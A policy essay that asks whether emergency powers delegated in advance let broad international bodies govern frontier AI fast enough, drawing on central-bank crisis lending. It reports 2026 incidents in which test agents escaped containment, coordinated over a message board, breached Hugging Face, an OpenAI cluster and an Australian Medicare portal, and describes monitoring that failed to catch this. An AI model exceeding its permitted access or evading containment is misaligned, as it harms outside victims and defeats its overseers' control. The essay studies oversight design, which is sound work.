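# Emergency powers delegated in advance: can shared control of frontier AI act fast enough?

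## What is the speed objection, and how would delegation in advance answer it?

An emergency power delegated in advance is one that a large decision-making body grants to a small office before any crisis, so that the office can act without waiting for the body to meet. Central banks use such powers to lend during financial panics, and the head of the World Health Organization uses one to declare an international health emergency. Policy researchers have begun to propose similar powers for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

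These proposals are part of a wider dispute over who should make decisions about frontier AI, which is built by a few companies, most of them in the United States and China. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In November he told a summit in Barbados that poorer countries must help to shape international decisions on AI, as Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reported. He is in effect asking for decision rights, meaning a recognised share in decisions to develop, release or stop frontier AI. These differ from a share of the benefits, because a country may get cheap access to a model, or even part of the profits, while others decide what to build and when to release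 it.

If many countries had decision rights, they would most likely exercise them through a broad body, meaning an assembly, treaty conference or legislature in which many parties have a vote. Broad bodies meet at intervals and take time to argue, so many of them rely on a standing authority, a small permanent office or board that acts for them between meetings.

The owners of an apartment block use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. They meet once a year, and an extra meeting takes two weeks' notice, but a burst pipe can ruin a flat in an hour. So they vote beforehand that the caretaker may shut off the water and hire a plumber, up to a fixed sum, whenever a leak threatens the building, and must account for it at the next meeting. This gives the caretaker a pre-authorized emergency power, a power that the broad body grants before any crisis, stating who may use it, when, for what and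 for how long. The leak is the trigger, the condition that must hold, or that someone must judge to hold, before the caretaker may act. Hardly anyone would say the owners should lose their votes because they cannot meet in time to deal with a leak.

### The objection in premises

The speed objection holds that sharing decision rights over frontier AI broadly is unsafe because a large body cannot decide in time. John Locke made a similar point about legislatures in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he observed that the lawmaking power is not always in session and "is usually too numerous, and so too slow" for executive work. The argument about AI has three premises.

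1. Someone must make some decisions about frontier AI within hours or days.
2. A broad body cannot decide that fast.
3. If decision rights are broad, the broad body makes those decisions.

From these it follows that some urgent decisions will come too late, and so that broad decision rights are unsafe.

Some existing rules already assume the timescale in the first premise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, these deadlines are for reporting, and they don't show that a regulator must act within two days of receiving a report.

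The obvious evidence for the second premise is the record of the United Nations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. A former adviser to Kenya's UN mission told him that governments can next review the two bodies, and perhaps strengthen them, only in 2027 or 2028. AI developers would consider this slow. But the record is of governments building institutions, so it is weaker evidence of how they would vote during a disaster. The adviser also pointed out that member states may bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time.

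Some people reject the second premise outright. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, urges governments to consider a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee frontier AI. It argues that governments "know how to move quickly when they want", citing the International Energy Agency, which they founded after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they set up in 1989 against money laundering. But both examples show governments founding a body quickly, and a government that can do that may still be far too slow to stop an AI system that is already doing damage.

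The case for delegation in advance does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because its defender can accept the first two premises and reject the third. A party can hold a decision right without taking every decision itself. It can vote beforehand on the trigger, on who runs the authority and on what measures the authority may order, then vote afterwards to confirm or undo the measure taken. The standing authority, which can be as small and quick as the members like, makes the urgent decision in between.

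How satisfying this is depends on how many important decisions fall in between. A government that cares most about whether a particular system keeps running on a particular night may find a vote on general rules two years earlier a poor substitute for a vote that night. Members can keep more control by writing a narrow trigger, but it will cover fewer dangers. Locke recognized that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, which was one of his reasons for leaving rulers some discretion.

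The broad body must also agree on the rules, and it will negotiate them at its usual pace. It may not finish before it needs them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, argues that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis, citing the League of Nations and the United Nations, which each followed a world war. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, draw a similar conclusion from the Chernobyl accident and the financial crisis of 2007–08. If both are right, states may not delegate emergency powers over AI until after a first disaster, so the powers would be available only for later ones.

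### Slowness in an emergency and slowness in daily work

Critics also object to broad decision rights outside emergencies. Developing frontier AI takes a steady stream of ordinary decisions about what to train, how much computing power to buy and when to release a model. If many governments have to agree on each one, critics argue, the work slows down and rivals pull ahead.

William MacAskill states this version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He lists more bureaucracy as a disadvantage of an international project compared with one that the US government runs alone, and says it could lead to falling behind competitors or to incompetence that ends in an AI takeover. He does not estimate how long the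 delays would be. He also says that countries that pool their resources might gain a larger lead over competitors, and so have more room to pause. On balance, he tentatively favours an international project.

Wilkinson and colleagues touch on both versions of the objection. They write that the United Nations lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep pace with the technology, and that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis. But they put at least as much weight on missing enforcement powers, budget cuts and a habit of bargaining down to whatever everyone can accept, none of which a faster voting procedure would fix. They want governments to prepare for a crisis, including by defining triggers beforehand, and they do not conclude that many countries should have no say.

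Among governments, the United States comes closest to the daily-work version. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that his government totally rejects global governance of AI, and that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He repeated the rejection before the UN Security Council in September, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, this time on the grounds of sovereignty. He argued that each country's representatives should legislate for their own people. Someone who holds that view would oppose an international authority however fast it could act.

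The daily-work version of the objection is strongest when serious rivals are outside the arrangement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the present situation as a race whose participants want to slow down, or say they do, but can't because the others would overtake them. A coalition that binds only its own members has the same problem, and loses ground to outside rivals with each week it deliberates. Under an agreement that bound every serious developer, deliberation would still take time, but no developer would fall behind because of it. MacAskill's project is meant to come close to this, since its members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

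The two versions also differ in what happens when the voters fail to decide. In an emergency, the dangerous system usually keeps running. In daily work, the voters' own project may stall while others advance. The default rule therefore matters a good deal, because it determines whether an action goes ahead unless the voters block it or waits until they approve it.

Emergency powers delegated in advance answer the speed objection only for emergencies. They don't speed up ordinary decisions. To do that, the members would have to hand over daily management permanently and keep their votes for a short list of large questions, which is roughly what MacAskill proposes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have meaningful influence over relatively few decisions while the United States ran the project day to day, and that this makes the project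 less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy. Permanent management by one member reduces everyone else's decision rights, whereas an emergency power transfers them only for a limited purpose and a limited time.

### Improvised powers and automatic rules

A government that lacks a suitable power can still act fast in a crisis by improvising one. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it could no longer provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a licence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble before the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to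 suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

The department acted quickly, but its order had weaknesses. It relied on a 2018 export-control law, and Rasser reports that it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on American servers receives an export. A customer of Anthropic sued within eleven days. The department claimed a power that Congress had already granted but had not designed for this use, and Rasser complains that there was no trusted process for checking the evidence or choosing a remedy in proportion to it. Anthropic did not dispute that the government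 should be able to block unsafe deployments, but *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company wanted this done through a statutory process. For decision rights, the order's reach matters as much as its legal basis, because one government's decision cut off both models for customers all over the world.

Locke defended a ruler's power to improvise for the public good without direction from the law, and sometimes even against it. He called this power prerogative. A power authorized in advance also allows fast action, but its holder acts under a rule that others wrote and can be held to it.

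At the other extreme, the rule can operate automatically, with nobody holding the power. On 6 May 2010, as American share prices collapsed within minutes, an automatic mechanism at a Chicago exchange halted trading in a widely used stock-index future. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices steadied and soon recovered most of their losses. No committee could have acted that quickly. But the mechanism used market data that a computer can read continuously, and its designers had decided beforehand which pattern should trigger it. A comparable measurement is much harder to name for an AI system that has begun to deceive its operators, or for a model whose safeguards someone claims to have broken. Someone has to judge, at the least, whether such a claim is true. With a pre-authorized power, a person or a board makes that judgment between the trigger and the act, which slows the response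 somewhat.

### What the standing authority would need

A standing authority for frontier AI would have to meet four conditions for the third premise to be false in practice.

The authority must learn of the danger before it can act. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. In the June episode, the warning reached the US government because one company's chief executive chose to pass it on. An authority that relies on companies to volunteer warnings may be allowed to act within an hour but learn of the problem a month late.

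The authority must already have the power to act in this kind of case, granted in terms that a court or a reluctant member state will accept. Otherwise, the time saved by not holding a vote will go into arguing over whether it had the right to act.

An international office with emergency powers must be able to carry out its order. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are able to slow or stop AI. The Commerce Department could rely on Anthropic to switch off its own models because the company is subject to American law. The office could not enforce an order against a developer in this way unless the host government lent it the authority, or its members had some technical means of stopping the machines themselves.

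The authority must also remain under the control of the members who appointed it. They need ways to review what it did, reverse it and replace the people in charge, and they may want a sunset, a date on which any emergency measure ends unless they renew it. This control may help the authority act quickly. In their study of past crises, Wilkinson and colleagues found that an authority could decide rapidly where others recognised it as legitimate, but that responses fragmented or stalled where they contested it. Members have less reason to resist an order if they trust that they can undo it later. If they cannot undo it, the authority may well act in time, but its many member countries will have given up the decision rights that the arrangement was meant to protect.

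## How fast would a decision about frontier AI have to be made?

Responding to a dangerous AI system involves four steps, each of which takes time. Someone has to detect that something has happened. Investigators have to find out which system caused it, who runs it and whether it is still active. Whoever holds the power has to decide what to do, and then someone has to carry out the order. Replacing a vote with a standing authority shortens the decision, but detection, investigation and execution take as long as before.

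How much delegation helps depends on how long the rest of the response takes. Suppose a broad body needs two weeks to convene and vote, while a small board needs one day, so delegation saves 13 days. If everything else takes 12 days, delegation halves the response time, from 26 days to 13. If everything else takes 88 days, the response time falls only from 102 days to 89. Both of these totals come from real incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on computers) broke into outside systems while OpenAI was training and testing them.

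### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that it meant to keep cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in these tests reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

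Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but does not identify the model behind it. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and learned what the agents had done but not whose they were. It says the analysis took hours where it would usually take days. It lost some time at first because commercial AI models refused to process the attack data, and it had to switch to a model on its own machines.

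OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that a security alert showed odd activity in the company's own network on 19 July, and that it began stopping the tests the same day. It still saw no link to Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found the link on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

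An authority that wanted to act on 16 July would have had nobody to address its order to, and a wrong guess about the agent's origin could have done harm. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks an international crisis would have followed if the model had come from a Chinese company. The agent was looking for answers to a test, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later analysis told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things". Governments would presumably respond to that differently than to sabotage by a rival state.

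OpenAI made its decision within hours of understanding the situation. Carrying it out took longer, even though the machines were its own. By 23 July, the company had shut down all known work involving the family of models responsible. It stopped training the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

In this case, a vote requiring two weeks' notice would have been the longest delay, because detection, investigation and most of the execution each took about a week or less. This gives some support to the objection that shared control is too slow, and it also supports delegating emergency powers in advance.

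Any decision made after the discovery, including the vote, would have come too late to affect the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every coordinator they identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. A slow decision would have done harm later, inside OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI didn't need a vote to remove them, but if it had, they could have kept that access while the voters assembled.

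OpenAI also had an earlier chance to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to halt it. A different team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how significant this was. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

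The June alarm came 14 days before the attack. The people who received it could have stopped the test but promptly decided not to because they misjudged it, so a faster procedure would not have helped. A broad body could have used those two weeks only if someone had told it about the alarm and it had judged the situation more accurately than OpenAI's staff did. These internal dates come from OpenAI's account, since Wijk and colleagues spent their six days at the company studying the agents' behavior and did not examine the company's response.

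### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

In June OpenAI was running an experimental model on research questions, one of them about public spending on medicines. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website, a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

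Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had noted the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access. The team found it during a review of old training and test runs that it began because of the Hugging Face attack, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The Australian government had not noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

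OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The 84 days in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from the American date of the access. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They saw it the following afternoon, began to test the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Executives discussed taking the portal offline, agreed, and had it down by six that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

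The decision took less than a day out of roughly three months. A vote would have been the longest delay only if it had taken more than 55 days. Some international bodies are that slow, but an emergency session at two weeks' notice would have added only about a seventh to the total time.

The 29 days are harder to classify. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*), which would make them part of establishing the cause. But the company could have sent a warning at once and investigated afterwards. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). So some of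 the delay came from the developer's decision about what to disclose and when. A standing authority cannot shorten that part of the delay by acting quickly, but a deadline for reports might. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the Australian government agreed in November to consider one.

Better monitoring seems to have made a large difference already. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, given at a hearing about its failures. If it is accurate, the time from access to warning fell from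 84 days to two without any change in who makes the decisions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, discloses that Claude models had similarly gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest intrusions dated from April and that two of the three victims had not noticed them.

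Anthropic discovered the breaches only after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and it published its findings nine days later. Almost all of the delay, at least three months for the earliest intrusions, was therefore due to a failure to detect them. A vote would have been the main cause of delay only if it had taken even longer. Both companies' reviews followed the Hugging Face attack, so these later discoveries depended partly on one victim noticing an intrusion and disclosing it publicly.

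### Crises that leave minutes or hours

These cases stayed hidden for so long partly because they did little harm. If an AI system shut down a power grid, everyone would notice at once, and deciding would take up a much larger share of the response time than it did in these cases. In that respect, the speed objection is probably stronger than the 2026 record suggests.

The agents also moved quickly once they had an opening. In Willison's timeline, they went from a single foothold at Hugging Face to control of several clusters in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents turned to the attack on 11 July, and that over 90 per cent of those active on the shared message board in that period soon joined in. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years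 to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. He was arguing for new laws, and his figures cover cyberattacks in general, but they also suggest that attacks can now happen quickly.

Of the companies involved, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and OpenAI wants safeguards that operate as fast as the agents do. If a crisis leaves only minutes, a standing authority that has to convene its members and review evidence will also be too late. Only an automatic stop, or someone already watching the system with permission to stop it, could act in time. The broad body can authorize either beforehand, but the decision then passes to people or machines close to the system, and probably to the developer's own staff.

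This makes outsiders more dependent on the developer, which may be the only party that knows of a problem. For nearly a month, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. In two of Anthropic's three cases, even the victim could not have raised the alarm. Governments could reduce this dependence by putting their own observers inside the companies or requiring live access to monitoring data.

One way to save time is to act before knowing the full cause. On 19 July, OpenAI started stopping tests without knowing whether they were connected to Hugging Face. A company loses little by interrupting its own test. Cutting off a product that millions of people use, or accusing a foreign developer, has far more serious consequences. A board can act on limited evidence when the measure is easy to undo, but otherwise it may have to wait for the investigators, even if it could decide quickly.

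### Decisions that can take weeks or months

Many decisions about frontier AI involve no emergency. For these, the main concern is how much the technology changes while the voters deliberate. One rough measure of that change is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimates a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software.

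If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months, which is about 1.2 after one month, 2.8 after six months and 64 after two years. A rule written for systems that can do a two-hour job would, two years later, apply to systems that can do a 128-hour job, or more than three working weeks.

The figure of four months has some support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, but about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The choice of doubling time matters little for a short delay,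 but much more as the delay grows.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3 times | 4.1 times | about 300 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |

METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models had already reached that range, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. A horizon 64 times longer also does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, but it does mean that people who wrote a rule two years ago were thinking about much weaker systems.

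A broad body can partly make up for its slowness by starting before a safeguard is needed. If it wants the safeguard to apply once models reach a certain horizon, and it needs a month to vote, it can start the process when models reach about five-sixths of that level. A body that needs six months has to start at a little over a third, and one that needs two years has to start at one sixty-fourth, when its members can hardly know what they are regulating. On these numbers, a body that votes within a month or two of a proposal is fast enough for general rules, but one that takes two years is too slow. The UN's two AI bodies are closer to the slow end of that range.

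### Four decisions in order of urgency

The most urgent decision is whether to halt a training or test run in which a model is already misbehaving. Judging by the Hugging Face attack, this decision has to be made within minutes to hours, and a vote or a board that first has to assemble can't be relied on to act that quickly. The person or mechanism that stops the run therefore has to be in place beforehand. Voters lose little by delegating this decision, because the developer can usually restart a run it stopped by mistake.

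A decision to cut off access to a released model can usually take somewhat longer, from hours to a few days. The danger grows as more people learn how to misuse the model, but there may be time to check the evidence. The US government took about a day over its June order against Anthropic. A standing authority is most useful for decisions like this, which are too urgent for a large assembly and too consequential to leave to an automatic rule or one official's first impression.

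A decision-making body can spend weeks or a few months revising a threshold, such as the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A broad body could do this itself if it met several times a year and did not need every member's consent. How often it must revise thresholds depends on how its members first write the triggers.

Approving a release can wait longest if the model stays unreleased until the voters agree. A late approval then costs the developer money, keeps a useful product from the public, and may let rivals outside the arrangement catch up, but it does not give anyone access to a dangerous model. If the release goes ahead unless the voters block it, they must decide before the developer's launch date. Even a strict approval rule covers only part of the danger. A vote on releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, because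 models that OpenAI never intended to release drove both.

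## How do central banks act within days under rules made by others?

A bank takes deposits that its customers can withdraw at any time, and lends most of the money for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans, so its assets exceed its debts by $5 million. If worried customers ask for $30 million in one day, the bank has to raise $20 million by selling loans. If buyers know it is desperate and pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $25 million of loans, and the $5 million loss uses up its entire surplus. The bank could have repaid everyone eventually, but now it is close to failure, and each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others, which is what drives a bank run.

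A central bank can stop the run by lending the $20 million and taking the loans as security. It never runs short, because it creates the money it lends. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule that in a panic, a central bank should lend freely, on good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The collateral protects the central bank if the borrower fails, and the high rate discourages anyone who can still borrow elsewhere. A central bank that lends to solvent institutions when no one else will is called a lender of last resort. The difficulty is judging, sometimes overnight, whether a bank is only short of cash or has lost too much to repay its debts.

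A legislature could hardly vote on each of these loans. Its members would need to see the bank's confidential accounts, and a public debate about whether the bank needed help would prompt depositors to withdraw their money. Legislatures are also too slow, because a bank can lose its deposits in two days. In 2008 the US Congress took 13 days to approve $700 billion for buying troubled assets, which was fast for a law on that scale. The Treasury asked for the money on 20 September. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, American share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October.

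### Section 13(3)

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, routinely lends to ordinary banks. It can lend to other firms only under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in July 1932. Wheelock explains in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* that thousands of banks had failed by then and many survivors had become more cautious about lending.

The trigger is "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase that Congress did not define. The Federal Reserve's seven-seat Board of Governors judges whether such circumstances exist, and at least five members must vote for the loan. The Federal Reserve (2015) lists two more of the older conditions in the introduction to a rule on emergency lending. The lending Reserve Bank, one of 12 regional banks, had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and the loan had to be secured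 to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) argues from the history of the 1932 law that Congress meant the trigger to be broad.

Even five votes can be hard to collect in an emergency. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024), if fewer than five members can be reached, those available may approve a loan by unanimous vote, provided there are at least two of them. The Board relied on this exception on 14 March 2008, when one of its five members was travelling and the other four approved a loan to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns open over the weekend.

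That loan was part of a revival of section 13(3), under which the Federal Reserve had made only small loans in the 1930s. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) notes that the Fed did not lend to non-bank financial firms again until the crisis of 2007–09. It then used the power to set up six broad lending programmes and to lend to single firms.

### AIG and Lehman Brothers

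The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008, after officials had spent the weekend looking for a buyer. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve Board authorized a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed large amounts of mortgage debt. AIG paid a high interest rate and pledged its assets, as Bagehot would have advised. However, the government also received a 79.9 per cent stake in AIG, which is not a normal condition of a central bank loan.

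The officials in charge said afterwards that the law had left them no choice but to let Lehman fail. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that the firm did not have enough good collateral for a loan large enough to save it, so the Reserve Bank could not have been satisfied with its security. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman did have enough collateral, and he found no sign that officials had examined it closely before they refused. In his view, they let the firm fail largely for political reasons, after strong public criticism of earlier rescues.

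The wording of section 13(3) can't settle this dispute. A loan must be secured to the lender's satisfaction, so a lender that doesn't want to lend can always find the security inadequate. With the same five votes, the Fed could rescue one firm and leave another to fail within two days, and outsiders still can't say for certain whether law or policy made the difference. This is a serious weakness in a power that a legislature has supposedly limited in advance.

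The need for a shareholder vote also contributed to Lehman's failure. Barclays, a British bank, was willing to buy the firm, but British rules required Barclays' shareholders to approve a guarantee of Lehman's debts first. The regulator would not waive the requirement over the weekend, and Lehman could not wait for a vote.

The AIG stake led to years of litigation. A federal court in New York deferred to the Federal Reserve in 2012. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but awarded no damages to Starr International, the AIG shareholder that had sued. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG and Starr could not bring it on its own behalf.

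### What Congress changed in 2010

Congress rewrote section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It kept the trigger and the five-vote requirement but restricted the lending the Board could authorise. Under the current text, as the Federal Reserve reproduces it, the Board may lend only through programmes with "broad-based eligibility", which excludes any programme designed to save a single company from bankruptcy. Insolvent borrowers may not take part, and the Secretary of the Treasury must approve each programme beforehand. The Board must explain its decision to two committees of Congress within seven days, naming the borrowers and the terms, and update the committees every 30 days while any loan remains unpaid. In a letter to Senator David Vitter, the Federal Reserve (2015) acknowledged that it could no longer lend to keep a failing firm out of bankruptcy.

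In 2015 the Board added its own rule that a programme stops making new loans after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary agree to renew it.

The new limits did not noticeably slow the Federal Reserve in March 2020, when the pandemic froze markets for short-term debt. The Board announced its first new programme on 17 March and one to buy corporate bonds on 23 March, with the Treasury's approval each time. The Board had exactly five members, so each had a veto. Four days after the bond announcement, Congress passed the CARES Act, which supplied up to $454 billion to absorb losses on the Federal Reserve's programmes. Seligson (2025) traces the legal basis of part of the bond programme to the two laws together. By 9 April the announced programmes could provide up to $2.3 trillion.

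Much of this money was never used. The two corporate bond facilities could buy up to $750 billion but bought about $14 billion. Companies could borrow again soon after the announcement, weeks before the first purchase, because investors believed the central bank would buy if it had to. Investors would have had less reason to believe this if each purchase had depended on a later vote in Congress.

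The need for Treasury approval also let an elected government end the programmes. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend those that relied on CARES Act money. The Federal Reserve said publicly that it would rather keep all the programmes, but the CARES Act ones closed on 31 December.

### Three approvals in one weekend

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and had asked for about $100 billion more by Friday, when California closed the bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit, so companies across the country did not know whether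 they could pay their staff.

American law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which rules out paying uninsured depositors. The systemic risk exception allows the FDIC to protect them if the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board must recommend this, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree after consulting the President. With five members on the FDIC's board and six on the Federal Reserve's, the decision needed four votes from each.

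Both boards voted unanimously on Sunday 12 March, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, approved. New York closed a second lender, Signature Bank, the same day. Early that evening the three institutions announced that depositors at both banks would have access to all their money on Monday. They also announced a new lending programme under section 13(3), which needed five votes at the Federal Reserve and a second approval from Yellen.

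Several bodies can therefore share an emergency decision and still take it in about two days. It helped that the boards were small, that their staff were already studying the same bank, and that everyone knew Asian markets would open on Sunday evening. Getting several approvals might take longer if the members disagreed about the danger or had no deadline.

The decision still came too late to save Silicon Valley Bank. On Thursday the bank had tried to borrow more from the Federal Reserve through the ordinary route, which needed no board vote, but it had not tested the procedure beforehand and could not transfer its collateral to the central bank in time. As in the AI incidents of 2026, the right to act quickly was of little use without practical preparation.

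The FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks that weekend cost about $16 billion, which it recovered mainly from larger banks. The law requires Congress's audit office to review each use of the exception. The office cannot take the money back from the depositors, so Congress can use its review to change the rules but not to reverse the decision.

### Lending that goes ahead unless two-thirds object

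In the 21 countries that use the euro, national central banks may give emergency liquidity assistance to a solvent bank in difficulty without the prior approval that is usually required. Each national central bank bears any losses on its own lending. The European Central Bank (ECB) cannot order them to lend, but its Governing Council, made up of the national governors and six ECB executives, can stop the lending if it interferes with the common monetary policy.

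Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), a national central bank must report the details of any emergency loan within two business days. If it expects to lend one banking group more than €500 million, it should inform the ECB's executives before it lends. Above €2 billion, the executives decide whether to put the matter to the Governing Council, and the loan may go ahead unless the Council prohibits it within 24 hours with two-thirds of the votes. If a day is too long to wait, the national central bank may lend overnight while the Council decides. The borrower normally pays at least one percentage point more than the ECB's overnight lending rate, and lending beyond 12 months requires the Council's non-objection.

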